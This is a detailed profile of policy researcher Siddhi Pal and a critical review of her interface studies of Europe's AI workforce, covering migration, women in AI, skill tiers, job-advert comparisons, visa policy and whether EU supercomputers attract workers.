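# Siddhi Pal: career and research on Europe's AI workforce at interface

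## Education, earlier posts and role at interface

Siddhi Pal is a policy researcher who studies where Europe's AI workers trained, which countries they move to and which skills employers struggle to find. She leads work on AI and labour markets at interface, a European technology-policy think tank in Berlin that was called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) until 2024. Since July 2024 she has published there on migration, the gender gap in AI jobs and a way of sorting AI workers by technical skill. Her latest papers, from August and September 2026, cover AI training at work and Germany's AI workforce. She writes for policymakers, nearly always with co-authors.

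In her papers, Pal uses the term "AI talent" for the people she counts, but it has no fixed definition. It can mean only the engineers who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or it can also include a project manager who uses a chatbot every day. Any count depends heavily on the definition, and the same country can look quite different in two of Pal's own papers.

### Education and earlier posts

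Pal has master's degrees in public policy from Oxford and in organisational and social psychology from the London School of Economics, according to *Siddhi Pal*, her staff biography at interface. Her contributor page at the international-affairs magazine Diplomatic Courier, also titled *Siddhi Pal*, lists the same degrees. Neither biography says when she received them or mentions a first degree.

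Her earlier jobs were in two rather different fields. In India she led programmes for Girl Up, a gender-justice campaign of the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN. Girl Up says its regional team in India trains girls to become leaders and activists for gender equality. It counts more than 12,000 young members in over 800 clubs across 26 Indian states and union territories. Those figures cover the whole movement in India since 2018, and the biographies do not list which parts of it Pal ran.

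In Britain she was a Policy Advisor at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where she worked on the "advanced digital skills gap", the difference between the specialist digital skills employers want and those that workers have. According to the staff biography, she also advised on making the digital workforce more inclusive. She continued to work on both subjects at interface, where one of her first studies looked at how few women work in AI.

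No biography gives a start or end date for either job. The British government created DSIT in February 2023, and interface published Pal's first brief on 31 July 2024, so she must have changed employers between those two dates. She had probably arrived some time before the brief came out, since she and her co-author first had to analyse the data for it. In an interview given after October 2025, she said that AI talent had been her research focus for two years, which would fit a start in late 2023 or the first half of 2024 but does not prove it. The start of her government work is harder to date because DSIT took over staff from older departments, so she could have been advising on digital skills before DSIT existed. The Girl Up job probably dates from 2018 or later, but it is unclear whether it came before, between or after her two master's degrees.

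Outside her main job, Pal is a speaker and consultant who has represented young people's views at the World Economic Forum in Davos and at the UN General Assembly, according to her staff biography. According to the magazine Diplomatic Courier, she belongs to its Expert Network and is an advisory member of the Young Leaders Forum at Ingka, the company that runs most IKEA stores. Neither page gives years for these roles.

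### interface and the Carl Zeiss Stiftung project

On its home page, *Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe*, the think tank interface describes its field as information technology and public policy. Its stated goal is to give political decision-makers and the public the expertise they need to put the public interest first. Its subjects include AI, cybersecurity, state surveillance, computer chips and online platforms.

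A notice at the front of Pal's first brief, Hemmen and Pal's *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (2024), explains why the think tank changed its name. The team had been building it since 2014, focusing mainly on German technology policy. They had come to believe that no country could handle the challenges of technology alone, and their experts were already working across Europe. They now wanted to become "a fully-fledged European Think Tank", and one of the most visible steps that year was adopting a name that people abroad could pronounce more easily. They also promised that their experts would stay active in German debates, and the organisation kept its seat in Berlin.

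The research on AI talent that Pal joined also expanded beyond Germany. Before her first brief, Pegah Maham, Stefan Heumann, Wiebke Denkena, Laurenz Hemmen and Anna Semenova had published a study that tracked people into and out of Germany's top AI doctoral programmes. Hemmen and Pal then extended this research to the rest of Europe and beyond in their 2024 brief.

The Carl Zeiss Stiftung, the German foundation that owns the optics company Zeiss, funded the work through a project titled "Strength and weaknesses of the German and European AI ecosystem - talent in the focus". Hemmen and Pal credited the project in Pal's first interface paper, in July 2024. Pal and her colleague Catherine Schneider credited it again in her latest, *Germany's AI Divide*, in September 2026.

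The German paper comes closest to answering the project's title, at least for Germany. Pal and Schneider asked whether Germany's AI talent works in industries where the country has a chance to compete. Using data from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles and job postings, they found about 117,000 AI professionals in Germany, twice as many as in Italy, which has the next largest AI workforce in the EU. Their answer was a qualified yes. Nearly 18,000 of these people, about 15%, work in automotive services, industrial manufacturing or electronics manufacturing, where Germany already has strong companies. The big exception is healthcare, which the federal AI strategy names as a priority but which employs only about 3,500 AI professionals, or 3% of the total.

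The "yes" rests partly on a claim that German AI start-ups specialise most heavily in those same industrial fields, but the evidence is mixed. Of the 2,469 AI companies that Pal and Schneider examined, 557 work on enterprise software and 211 on health, the two most common areas. The claim holds up better as a comparison with other countries, since Germany has a third of the EU's AI start-ups in manufacturing and supply chains. Some of the employment figures are also inconsistent. The findings list about 27,000 AI professionals in IT services and 11,000 in education, while the recommendations give the 27,000 to education. This matters because Pal and Schneider want more people to move from universities into companies, and the number available to move depends on which figure is right.

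Their findings on geography are firmer. Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia together have almost two-thirds of the country's AI professionals, but Berlin has by far the most for its population, with about 407 per 100,000 inhabitants. People from abroad also tend to arrive in Berlin, where 38% of the AI workforce took a bachelor's degree outside Germany, compared with less than a quarter in North Rhine-Westphalia. Pal and Schneider conclude that Germany is better at attracting foreign specialists than at connecting them to its industrial regions. They would judge policy more by how many of these specialists are still in the country after five years than by how many visas Germany issues.

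Germany also shows how much the counting method matters. In 2024 Hemmen and Pal reported that nearly half of Germany's AI workforce had taken their undergraduate degrees abroad. Two years later, the share was well below that even in Berlin, the highest of the sixteen states. Pal and Schneider do say that the share of German-educated professionals is rising. But the gap between the two figures is not evidence of a trend, because the earlier one used LinkedIn's data and definition of AI talent, while the later one used Revelio Labs data and a different definition.

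### The EU plans behind the research

Much of Pal's work since 2025 responds to the AI Continent Action Plan, which the European Commission presented in April of that year. The plan aims to make the EU a leading AI region. *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (2025), an interface and CEPS study that Pal co-wrote, summarises its methods as better infrastructure, wider use of AI in key sectors and a larger pool of AI talent. According to interface's *AI Labour Markets*, the EU is mobilising €200 billion through this plan and the later Apply AI Strategy, which aims to get companies to use AI.

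AI Factories, the most concrete part of the infrastructure, are EU-backed centres that give companies and researchers access to supercomputers and help in using them for AI. Interface's *The Talent Domain* notes that the Action Plan provided for 13 of them across 17 member states. Germany has two: HammerHAI in Baden-Württemberg and JUPITER in North Rhine-Westphalia. Pal is interested in whether such centres draw skilled people to the places where governments build them.

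AI literacy, the third idea, comes from the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act defines it as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" people need to use AI systems in an informed way and be aware of their opportunities and risks. From February 2025, Article 4 required organisations that supply AI systems, or use them in their work, to try to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that an amendment softened this duty from July 2026, and organisations must now "support the development" of AI literacy.

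### Job titles, location and current post

Sources give different titles for Pal's role at interface. Her staff biography called her "Senior Policy Researcher AI" in both December 2025 and June 2026, although its opening sentence describes her as leading the think tank's research on AI and labour markets. *Solving Europe's AI talent equation*, Brussels AGI Collective's announcement of a talk in Brussels on 2 April 2026, used a more senior title, Lead for AI Workforce and Innovation. Diplomatic Courier uses the same title in an undated description. Interface's *The AI doom list is long. The political answers are still short*, a summary of a Politico article that quotes her, calls her Lead Researcher for Artificial Intelligence and Labour Markets.

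The most likely explanation is that nobody had updated the staff page. The website also listed two of Pal's colleagues, Christina Rupp and Julia Christina Hess, as senior policy researchers at various points between December 2025 and June 2026. Both were "Lead" by November 2026, so the think tank seems to have been changing titles more widely. The different names for Pal's area, "AI and Labour Markets" and "AI Workforce and Innovation", describe the same work.

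The think tank's address is in Berlin, but the introduction to one interview places Pal in Brussels, so it is not entirely clear where she works. She could be based in Brussels while working for a Berlin think tank, since much of her research concerns EU policy and her employer may well want someone near the Commission.

The latest dated statement that Pal holds the post is in the PDF of interface's *Germany's AI Divide*, from 2 September 2026, which lists her as "Lead - AI Workforce and Innovation" and gives an interface email address. The PDF of interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, from a week earlier, does the same. In November 2026, the staff list on interface's AI programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, did not include her, though the page listed both papers under her name.

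The November staff list is weak evidence that Pal's position has changed, because the website has left her out before. Its page on AI labour markets omitted her from the experts in February 2026, two months before the Brussels talk at which she appeared as lead. It omitted her again on 5 September, three days after the German paper came out. The web versions of the two latest papers also leave her out of the closing list of authors, but the PDFs include her. Pal was therefore still in the post at the start of September 2026.

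## Measuring Europe's AI workforce, July 2024 to July 2025

Official statistics reveal little about who works on AI in Europe because they sort people by occupation. In *Technical Tiers*, Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2025) give the example of two software engineers with the same job title, one who spends 80% of her time developing machine learning systems and another who does only conventional programming. A labour force survey would treat them alike. Pal and five co-authors, in changing combinations, tried to fill this gap with four studies between July 2024 and July 2025, all part of the Carl Zeiss Stiftung project. They used online career profiles and, in the last study, job adverts too.

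### Where AI workers trained

In July 2024, Hemmen and Pal examined where Europe's AI workers come from, using data and a preliminary analysis from the career network LinkedIn. They used LinkedIn's definition of AI talent, which covers members who list at least two AI skills or work in an AI occupation, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist. The fairly broad list of skills includes deep learning and computer vision, but also "data structures" and Pandas, a common tool for handling tables of data, so a programmer who listed only the last two would qualify.

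Hemmen and Pal used the country where each person took an undergraduate degree as a proxy for nationality. By this measure, 45% of Germany's AI talent and 47% of the UK's came from abroad, against about 30% in France. In Ireland, 28% had taken theirs in India. The EU figure of 37% is an average of the national percentages weighted by each country's total population, so it only approximates the share of EU AI workers with a foreign first degree. Italy, where nearly all AI workers trained at home, lowers the average by more than its number of AI workers would justify.

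The degree proxy works best where few foreigners study for a first degree. Fewer than 0.5% of India's undergraduates come from abroad, so people with Indian bachelor's degrees are almost certainly from India, and the Irish figure is probably one of the most reliable in the brief. The proxy is weaker for Britain and Austria, where foreigners make up 18% and 17% of undergraduates. An Indian who took a bachelor's degree in London and now works in Dublin would count as British, and someone who moved to Germany at 18 to study would count as German. The proxy can also count natives as foreigners. Almost all of Luxembourg's AI workers have foreign degrees, but many Luxembourgers study abroad and then go home. The proxy is also hard to apply to France, where many engineers go through preparatory classes and a *grande école* without taking a separate bachelor's degree.

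Hemmen and Pal argue that these errors cannot explain how international the AI workforce is. Only about 15% of all employees in Germany were foreign nationals in 2023, a third of the share they found in AI. The gap is wide enough to support their point, but its size is hard to interpret because the first figure is based on citizenship and the second on degrees. Other university graduates would also have been a fairer comparison than the whole workforce.

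The brief's warning about a brain drain is supported by less evidence. LinkedIn provided figures on moves between countries for only six destinations, covering January to early June 2024, and France was the only one that lost more AI workers than it gained. Hemmen and Pal still concluded that European countries were losing significant talent to the United States. These can both be true, since Germany lost people to the US but gained more from elsewhere. But five months of moves in six countries is weak evidence for a trend across Europe, and interface has since revisited the question with data from September 2025.

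The PDF of the brief credits Laurenz Hemmen first and Pal second, while the current web page credits Pal alone and thanks Hemmen, "the Data Scientist", for his data analysis. Neither version explains the difference. Since the brief consists mostly of data analysis, Hemmen must have contributed substantially.

### How many AI workers are women

Pal wrote her next study, *AI's Missing Link* (October 2024), with Ruggero Marino Lazzaroni, a data scientist at interface, and Paula Mendoza, a summer researcher there. Instead of relying on LinkedIn's definition, as Pal had before, they wrote their own rule for identifying AI workers and applied it to 659 million career profiles compiled by Revelio Labs. They found 1,587,621 AI workers worldwide, 22% of whom were women.

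There were two ways to qualify. One was to have held a job, at any time, with "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" or "AI" in its title. The other was to have at least one of 11 skills:

- machine learning, artificial intelligence, deep learning and neural networks
- computer vision, machine vision and natural language processing
- genetic algorithms
- the software tools CUDA, TensorFlow and scikit-learn

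The team chose these from a list of 8,705 and dropped some obvious choices that brought in the wrong people. "NLP", for example, usually means natural language processing in AI, but on many profiles it stood for neuro-linguistic programming, a technique that personal coaches use.

About 63% of the 1.6 million people qualified through skills alone, 26% through job titles alone and 10% through both. Roughly half of the skill matches relied on skills that Revelio Labs had predicted from the rest of a person's profile, rather than skills the person had listed. If that split also holds for people without an AI job title, about three in ten people were counted only because of predicted skills. The total also includes students and people who have left AI, so it is closer to a count of people who could work in AI than of people who do.

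The team looked up the online profiles of 100 of these people and could not confirm 16. Some of the 16 may have deleted or edited their profiles, so the true error rate could be lower. The team did not measure how many AI workers the rule missed, which is much harder to test.

Revelio Labs also guessed each person's gender from their first name. A person counted as a woman if the name was more than 50% likely to be female, and the team left out the 2.1% of people in the EU data who had no prediction. The brief says the guesses came from social security data in a note to one chart, but from national census registries in the methodology. The difference could matter in Europe. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, so a model trained on American records would count many Italian men as women. Milan had the highest share of women among Europe's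 main AI cities, at 30.7%, but it is hard to judge that figure without knowing which description is right.

In the brief, Pal and colleagues report a 51% "imbalance" in Portugal's AI workforce, which is the gap in percentage points between men's share and women's. Since the two shares add up to 100%, women make up about 24.5% and men 75.5%. Women's share is slightly above the world average, but Portugal stands out because men and women are almost equally represented in its general workforce. Germany has a wider gap in AI, about 59 points, with women making up only 20.3% of its AI workers.

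Women's share also falls with seniority, from about 29% at entry level to under 15% among senior executives. This is one of the more reliable results, because errors in guessing gender from names could produce it only if they differed between junior and senior staff. Part of the drop could be due to more women entering the field recently, and data from a single year cannot separate that from women leaving or missing promotion.

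Coverage is a bigger problem for comparing countries. *AI's Missing Link* (interface, 2024) divided the number of Revelio Labs profiles in each country by the size of its labour force. The result was 94% for the United States, 89% for the Netherlands, 25% for Germany, 23% for Poland, 8% for South Korea and 3% for Japan. Germany's figure may be low because Germans are more careful about privacy. AI workers are probably more likely than most people to have a public profile, so their coverage should be higher than these figures, but nobody knows by how much.

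Low coverage distorts head counts more than percentages. Germany's 20.3% could be about right even if most German AI workers are missing from the data, provided the missing workers have a similar mix of men and women. A ranking by AI workers per inhabitant is less reliable. The Netherlands and Luxembourg lead the EU on that measure, but both also have unusually high coverage. Revelio Labs weights its data to compensate for underrepresented places and jobs, which should help somewhat.

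### Three levels of AI skill

Both 2024 studies treated everyone in the AI workforce alike, whether they designed neural networks or had once listed machine learning as a skill. Policymakers, companies and academics told the team they needed finer distinctions. In April 2025 Pal and Lazzaroni, joined by Catherine Schneider, divided the same 1.6 million people into three groups, which they called Categories at first and Tiers from July.

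Tier 0 covers people who know something about AI but do not have a technical job, such as a project manager who oversees the introduction of an AI tool. Tier 1 covers software and data professionals, who may use basic machine learning methods such as linear regression. Tier 2 covers people whose current job involves developing, applying or researching deep learning, the family of methods behind image recognition and chatbots. The study also quotes the OECD's narrower definition of the AI workforce, which covers only people with the skills to "develop and maintain AI systems" and would exclude most of Tier 0.

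To sort people into tiers, Pal and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 profiles from India and from each of the 30 OECD members with more than 1,000 AI workers in the data. They gave each profile to Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, with instructions they had refined using software from Stanford. They had the model write out its reasoning about the person's education, skills and jobs before choosing a tier. The team also sorted 100 profiles by hand, and the model's tier matched theirs for 80.

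The study's summary describes "a sample of 1.6 million individuals", but the model classified only about 31,000 of them (2%), 1,000 from each of 31 countries. Samples of this size are good enough for estimating percentages. Chance alone would move a figure such as South Korea's 27% by less than three points in either direction.

The classifier is a greater source of doubt. It was tested on only 100 profiles, so the 95% interval for its accuracy is wide, at roughly 71% to 87%. The test also averaged only about three profiles for each of 31 countries, too few to tell whether the model handles a Korean profile as well as a British one. Pal and colleagues fairly note that similar studies reported accuracies of 58% to 83%. But they don't report which tiers the model confused, and this affects the results a good deal. If 15 people in every 100 truly belong in Tier 2 and the model wrongly put one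 in ten of the other 85 there, it would add eight or nine people and raise the measured share by more than half. Mistakes in the other direction would cancel some of this out, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show how much.

South Korea came first, with 27% of its AI workforce in Tier 2, followed by Israel with 23% and Japan with 20%. Poland and Germany led the EU, ranking fifth and sixth worldwide on the web page of interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) but fourth and fifth in the PDF. Pal and colleagues suggest that national AI strategies and strong research institutions may explain the leaders' positions, but they say this needs more research. Low coverage could also explain the South Korean and Japanese results. Revelio Labs has profiles for very few workers in either country, and those with public profiles may well be more specialised and internationally minded than the rest. That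 would raise the Tier 2 share even if the country did not have unusually many experts.

A country can also have a high Tier 2 share because it has few people in the other two tiers, not because it has many specialists. The study makes a similar point about countries with mature technology industries, such as the United States, which may employ more product managers and sales staff alongside their engineers.

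Finland had the highest share of women in Tier 2, at 39%, followed by Czechia at 31% and Italy at 28%. The average across the countries was 22%, and Japan had the lowest share, 11%. Pal and colleagues warn that the Finnish result could be due to a relatively small sample. If Tier 2 made up about 15% of the 1,000 Finnish profiles, as it did on average across Europe in the July study, the 39% would be based on about 150 people, and the true share could plausibly be between 31% and 47%. Finland would probably still rank near the top. In the October study, women had already made up more than 40% of all Finnish AI workers, but that figure also relied on guessing gender from first names, so it isn't an independent check.

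### Comparing workers with job adverts

The earlier studies had covered only the available workers, not what employers wanted. Pal and Schneider wrote the July 2025 study, *Solving Europe's AI talent equation*, with Laura Nurski, who heads the future of work research programme at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Lazzaroni was no longer an author, but the three thanked him for his data analysis.

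Pal, Schneider and Nurski used job adverts that Lightcast, a labour market analytics company, collected from thousands of websites in the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland. Of the 71.6 million adverts between May 2023 and April 2024, about 0.6 million (0.9%) mentioned at least one of 251 AI skills on Lightcast's list. The team assigned each skill to a tier by hand and classified each advert by the most advanced skill it named.

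The UK, Germany and France together had 57% of the AI adverts. Portugal and Cyprus had the highest shares of AI adverts among all adverts, at more than 3%, while France was near the bottom with less than 0.5%. Over a third of AI adverts in the Netherlands and Austria listed Tier 2 skills, whereas more than half of Finland's listed only Tier 0 skills. Almost two-thirds of all AI adverts were for jobs outside information technology, partly because there are so many more of those jobs. AI skills appeared in 4.3% of adverts for IT specialists and in 0.6% of the rest.

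The team then compared the adverts with the workers from the Revelio Labs data in the 19 countries that appeared in both. On average, the two groups divided as follows:

| Tier | Share of AI job adverts | Share of AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI-literate users | 29% | 22% |
| 1: software and data professionals | 47% | 63% |
| 2: AI researchers and engineers | 24% | 15% |

They also calculated the number of workers per advert. If a country had 20,000 AI workers and 15% of its sample was in Tier 2, they would estimate 3,000 Tier 2 workers. With 6,000 Tier 2 adverts over the year, the ratio would be 0.5. In many countries, the ratio was about one worker per advert in Tier 1 and less than half that in Tiers 0 and 2. Finland was an outlier, with about seven Tier 1 workers per advert. Greece, Italy, Norway and Switzerland also had relatively high ratios in every tier.

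Pal, Schneider and Nurski write in the study that the ratio of workers to adverts cannot serve as an indicator of shortage, because many of the workers are not looking for a job and the adverts were not all open at the same time. The percentages in the table can't show a shortage either. Each column adds up to 100%, so if Tier 1 has a larger share of workers than of adverts, the other tiers together must have a smaller share, however many workers there are in total. CEPS nevertheless refers to "surpluses and shortages" in its summary of the study. Pal went further in an interview after October 2025, saying that most unfilled vacancies were in Tiers 0 and 2 and that Tier 1 had more people than jobs.

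The study also applied a stricter test for Tier 2 to workers than to adverts. A worker qualified only if a language model, given the whole profile, classified their current job as involving deep learning, whereas an advert needed only to mention one advanced skill. This makes Tier 2 look larger among adverts than among workers, even if employers and workers are perfectly matched.

Tier 0 has a similar bias. An advert could qualify by asking for AI literacy or prompt engineering (writing good instructions for a chatbot). But the workers seem to come from the same pool of 1.6 million as before, which only included people with an AI job title or one of 11 mostly technical skills. A marketing manager who uses a chatbot all day but has never listed machine learning as a skill would not be in the data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a general form of this problem, in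 which researchers let their sorting rule define what an AI job is.

Both biases favour the result that Pal and her co-authors found, so the gaps in Tiers 0 and 2 are probably smaller than they look. They may still be real, since deep learning specialists take years to train and Europe is unlikely to have plenty of them. But the study cannot show how large the gaps are, and its comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Where Revelio Labs has few profiles, as in Germany, workers will seem scarcer than they are. Online adverts over-represent managerial and professional jobs and cover some countries better than others. Lightcast records when adverts open and close, which might have shown directly which jobs were hard to fill, but the comparison does not use those dates.

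The policy advice changed somewhat between the two 2025 studies. In April, Pal and colleagues wrote that companies could "efficiently" train Tier 1 staff for Tier 2 work when demand rose. In July, she and her co-authors warned that going from Tier 0 to Tier 2 could take several years of education and should not be the default for every worker. They preferred to add AI skills to existing jobs, for example by teaching business analysts or statisticians to use AI tools in their own field. The July appendix kept the advice about Tier 1 staff, which is compatible with the warning because a software developer has much less to learn than a project manager. Neither study measured how long such training takes or how often it succeeds.

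## Migration, visas and AI infrastructure, February 2025 to April 2026

In 2025 Pal began using these counts to argue about policy. She started with Europe's chances of attracting foreign specialists, then turned to the supercomputers the EU was paying for, which she expected to help its workforce less than the European Commission hoped.

### Three policy texts from early 2025

The first text was an optimistic op-ed, *The EU's AI moment can stop tech talent brain drain*, which The Parliament Magazine published on 11 February 2025, the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Pal argued that Europe was becoming a place where AI workers wanted to stay. She pointed to €200 billion of newly announced investment and to President Trump's hostility to immigration and diversity programmes, which she thought might push women in particular towards Europe. She welcomed the EU Talent Pool, a proposal to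 simplify immigration procedures, and a call by 12 countries for gender parity in AI, but made no proposal of her own.

Pal's optimism went beyond what her data supported. Seven months earlier, she and Hemmen had written that European countries were losing significant talent to the United States. Now she wrote that EU recruitment had become more international, citing the 37% of AI workers with a foreign first degree, but a single figure cannot show a change. It also counts an Italian working in Munich as foreign, so it is weak evidence of Europe's ability to attract people from outside Europe.

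By April she was more critical. On the day the Commission presented its AI Continent Action Plan, interface published her position statement on it. Pal objected that the plan tied "highly qualified" to formal qualifications and employment, which would shut out people who had learned about AI in bootcamps or online courses. She also wanted concrete measures to stop women dropping out before they reached senior posts, and targeted support for the regions that would host AI Factories. Her objection about bootcamps applies better to Tier 0 and some Tier 1 jobs than to Tier 2 research, which she and her co-authors think can take years of education.

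Her May op-ed for Diplomatic Courier, *Advanced AI Expert Migration*, was about Tier 2. She asked governments to train more specialists at home and to attract and keep foreign ones. Her main evidence was that, almost everywhere, the percentage for deep learning experts who trained abroad is at least as high as the percentage for those who trained locally. She probably meant that immigrants are at least as likely to be specialists as locally trained workers are. The other reading, that immigrant specialists outnumber locally trained ones, would be hard to believe of a country like Italy.

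Pal also described an "unprecedented exodus" of AI researchers from American institutions over the previous year, without giving a figure. Two months later, however, the consulting firm BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) found that flows of tech workers into the US had started falling more than two years before the policy changes, mostly because American tech companies were hiring less.

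### Italy's tax breaks

Pal and Schneider's first country study, *La Dolce Vita Paradox*, came out on 11 September 2025. Its web page credits only Schneider, but interface's publications list names both women as authors of this study and the later one on Finland. They used nearly 25,000 career profiles and seven interviews, and found that 87.9% of AI workers in Italy had taken their undergraduate degree there. Those who leave Italy go mostly to Switzerland. The interviewees attributed the departures to low pay, slow career progression and, for foreigners, employers who prefer Italians.

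Since 2010 Italy has tried to bring skilled people home with tax breaks. One scheme, *rientro dei cervelli* ("return of the brains"), exempted 70–90% of their income from tax until the government narrowed it because of €1.3 billion in lost revenue. Pal and Schneider want to restore the incentive but vary it by region, with exemptions of 80–90% for AI professionals who move to the south and 50–60% for those who choose the northern hubs.

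In their summary, they credit the scheme with drawing 75,000 Italians back in 2021. That seems to be everyone who returned that year, in any occupation, and some would have come anyway. A better figure is that eligible people became 27% more likely to return, although this isn't specific to AI either. One interviewee knew people who had gone abroad for two years just to come back and claim the discount. It is doubtful that a bigger exemption would fill the south with AI workers, since other interviewees said the jobs and strong universities are in the north.

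Women hold 35.4% of entry-level AI jobs in Italy but only 14.2% of senior ones. One interviewee described offices in Milan where the people still at their desks at nine in the evening were single men. Pal and Schneider recommend mandatory pay audits, flexible working and career programmes for women moving into senior roles. They also write that Revelio Labs trained its gender model on American assumptions about names, and that they could not confirm the predicted gender for 12% of a sample of 100 people. Milan's high share of women may therefore include some men with names such as Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's in the United States.

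Finally, they recommended simplifying visas for AI professionals, raising pay at home, and creating "AI talent corridors" to help people move between Italian cities and other European hubs.

### The American visa fee

In September 2025 the Trump administration raised the fee for a new H-1B petition, which American companies file to hire skilled foreigners, from $1,500 to $100,000. Pal responded in an op-ed written with Leonardo Quattrucci, a senior fellow at the think tank CFG who teaches innovation at Sciences Po in Paris. It first appeared in German in Tagesspiegel Background, and interface published the English version, *America's $100K H1B Visa Fee Just Created Europe's Biggest Tech Opportunity* (2025), on 22 October.

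They proposed an EU "Innovation Visa" that authorities would process within 48 hours and that would last at least five years. Company shares would count towards the salary requirement, spouses would automatically be allowed to work and holders could move freely around the EU. They criticised the Blue Card, the EU's existing permit for highly skilled workers, for taking 90 days to process and having 27 national versions. They also complained that applications "only grew" from 20,979 in 2016 to 89,037 in 2023, but that is more than a fourfold increase, so the slow processing and national differences are much better arguments.

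Pal and Quattrucci wrote that H-1B workers could fill Europe's "1.2 million gap". In *How Washington's visa overhaul could narrow Europe's tech gap*, Schaefer (2026) attributes this figure to Pal's research and describes it as a shortage of highly skilled tech workers. Neither article explains the calculation. The figure can't be a count of unfilled AI jobs, because Pal, Schneider and Nurski had found only about 0.6 million AI job adverts across the EU and three neighbouring countries in a year.

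There was also little evidence that these workers wanted to come. The main evidence was more than 1,000 messages to the head of Cleo, a start-up in Britain, where an EU visa would be no use. In January Pal made a narrower and more convincing case to Schaefer. She said the very best candidates might still choose America, but Europe should want the entry-level workers, who fit its lower salaries. By then the United States had also changed its visa lottery to favour the highest-paid applicants, so junior engineers were the most likely to need an alternative.

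The law poses a larger obstacle. A Commission spokesperson told Schaefer that member states decide how many economic migrants to admit. The Commission could propose a faster visa, but it could not make governments issue more visas.

### Do supercomputers attract workers?

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan describes powerful computers as "an important element for attracting academic, technical, and industrial talent". Pal and Schneider quote this at the start of *Decoupling Infrastructure and Talent*, their study of Finland, published on 13 January 2026. They set out to test whether computing capacity "automatically" attracts workers, a stronger claim than the Commission's.

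Pal and Schneider argue that supercomputers do not draw many workers, starting with the example of LUMI, a €200 million machine in the Finnish town of Kajaani that was Europe's fastest from 2022 to 2024. They count about 25,000 AI professionals in Finland, which they call modest beside France and Germany, and hardly any in Kainuu, the region around Kajaani. They attribute this to researchers using LUMI remotely. CSC, which runs the data centre, has its main offices in Espoo, near Helsinki, and some people who work on LUMI live in Denmark or India. Commercial data centres also need few staff. Google's campus in Hamina employs 400 people, including security guards and electricians.

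Pal thinks geography makes the problem worse. Most AI Factories will be far from existing AI workers, so each will have to find its own way of attracting staff. Many would come from other European hubs, leaving member states to compete for the same workers.

Finland's experience supports part of this argument, showing fairly clearly that a supercomputer need not bring AI workers to the place where it stands. The claim that LUMI did little for the country as a whole is much weaker, because Pal and Schneider do not compare the workforce before and after the machine opened. Finland's total of 25,000 AI workers is also not obviously small. In a country of about 5.6 million people, it is roughly 4.5 per 1,000 inhabitants, more than the 4.19 in Ireland, which interface ranked first in Europe three months later, so either Finland has done rather well or one of the two counts is wrong.

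Other things could have kept foreigners away. Pal and Schneider's six interviewees talked about the difficult language and the feeling that Finland is remote, and one said that most of the foreigners their organisation had managed to hire already had a partner or other ties there. In *Enriching human capital with more foreign talent*, the OECD's Kwak also lists language requirements and limited internships among the barriers. Without LUMI, Finland might have attracted even fewer people. The LUMI AI Factory did recruit some new experts, and it has trained hundreds of people.

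The claim about distance is harder to check. In the April 2025 position statement, Pal wrote that 10 of the 13 planned AI Factories were "not close enough" to existing talent pools, and interface repeats the figure on its page about AI labour markets. Neither text gives a maximum distance, a minimum size for a talent pool or a list of the ten sites, so nobody outside the think tank can reproduce the figure. In an interview after October 2025, Pal said the 13 would not be close to any existing talent pools, which seems to mean all of them. The Finnish study contains no such count. Ten is the better figure to use because interface published it twice in writing.

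Kyosovska and Renda (2025), two researchers at CEPS, reached a similar result using a different method. In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, they examined the locations of the factories, which by then numbered 19. According to AI World's summary, only three are in "hubs of AI excellence", in the regions of Paris, Stuttgart and Cologne. Munich, Eindhoven and Stockholm have none. The comparison is based on excellence in research and innovation rather than the number of workers nearby, but it makes Pal's general point about location more believable.

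Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the factories are for. The European Commission states on its fact page *AI Continent Action Plan* that their objective is to train and fine-tune AI models, which people can do from anywhere. Elsewhere it describes them as places that bring together computing power, data and talent, and as one-stop shops for start-ups, smaller companies and universities. Distance could matter more for that kind of support.

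Remote access explains why a supercomputer may not attract workers, but it also weakens Pal's warning that factories far from workers could "stand partially empty". A separate interface policy brief argues more cautiously that factories near large talent pools or in innovative regions may find it easier to win commercial users, while less advanced regions may struggle. The EU has also started to spread access more widely. By April 2026 it had 13 regional "antennas" alongside the 19 factories, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

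The recommendations from the Finnish case study are sensible, although the study proves less than it was meant to. Pal and Schneider want governments to plan for workers separately from machines, by placing training centres beside the computers, requiring operators to hire locally and partnering with nearby colleges before a site opens. To keep foreign recruits, they suggest English-language childcare, schools and healthcare, and support for recruits' partners. They also recommend several regional tech hubs, long-term gender equality policies and clearer routes from basic AI courses into jobs.

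### Who moved between 2024 and 2025

On 29 April 2026, interface published *Talent in, Talent out*, which compares Revelio Labs data from April 2024 and September 2025. The web page credits Schneider and Lazzaroni, but Science|Business, a news service on research policy, interviewed Pal as a co-author.

According to the brief, more AI workers now move from the US to Europe than the other way. This would reverse what Hemmen and Pal reported in 2024, and it contradicts *The AI brain drain* (Kiorri, January 2026), which said that many of Europe's best AI people were still leaving for the US, Britain and the Gulf. But the brief has no table of net flows by country, and Science|Business describes the underlying Revelio Labs figures as covering tech workers in general. Europe's net gain is also very small. Moves have slowed in both directions, but more so towards the US.

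For individual countries, Science|Business instead reported changes in the number of Tier 2 workers. The number rose by 117% in Italy, 87% in the Netherlands, 65% in Germany, 38% in Spain and 28% in Sweden, and fell by 9% in Poland and 45% in France. People can also join or leave Tier 2 by graduating, changing jobs or deleting a profile, so these figures don't measure migration alone. Science|Business warns that some of the changes may come from the method.

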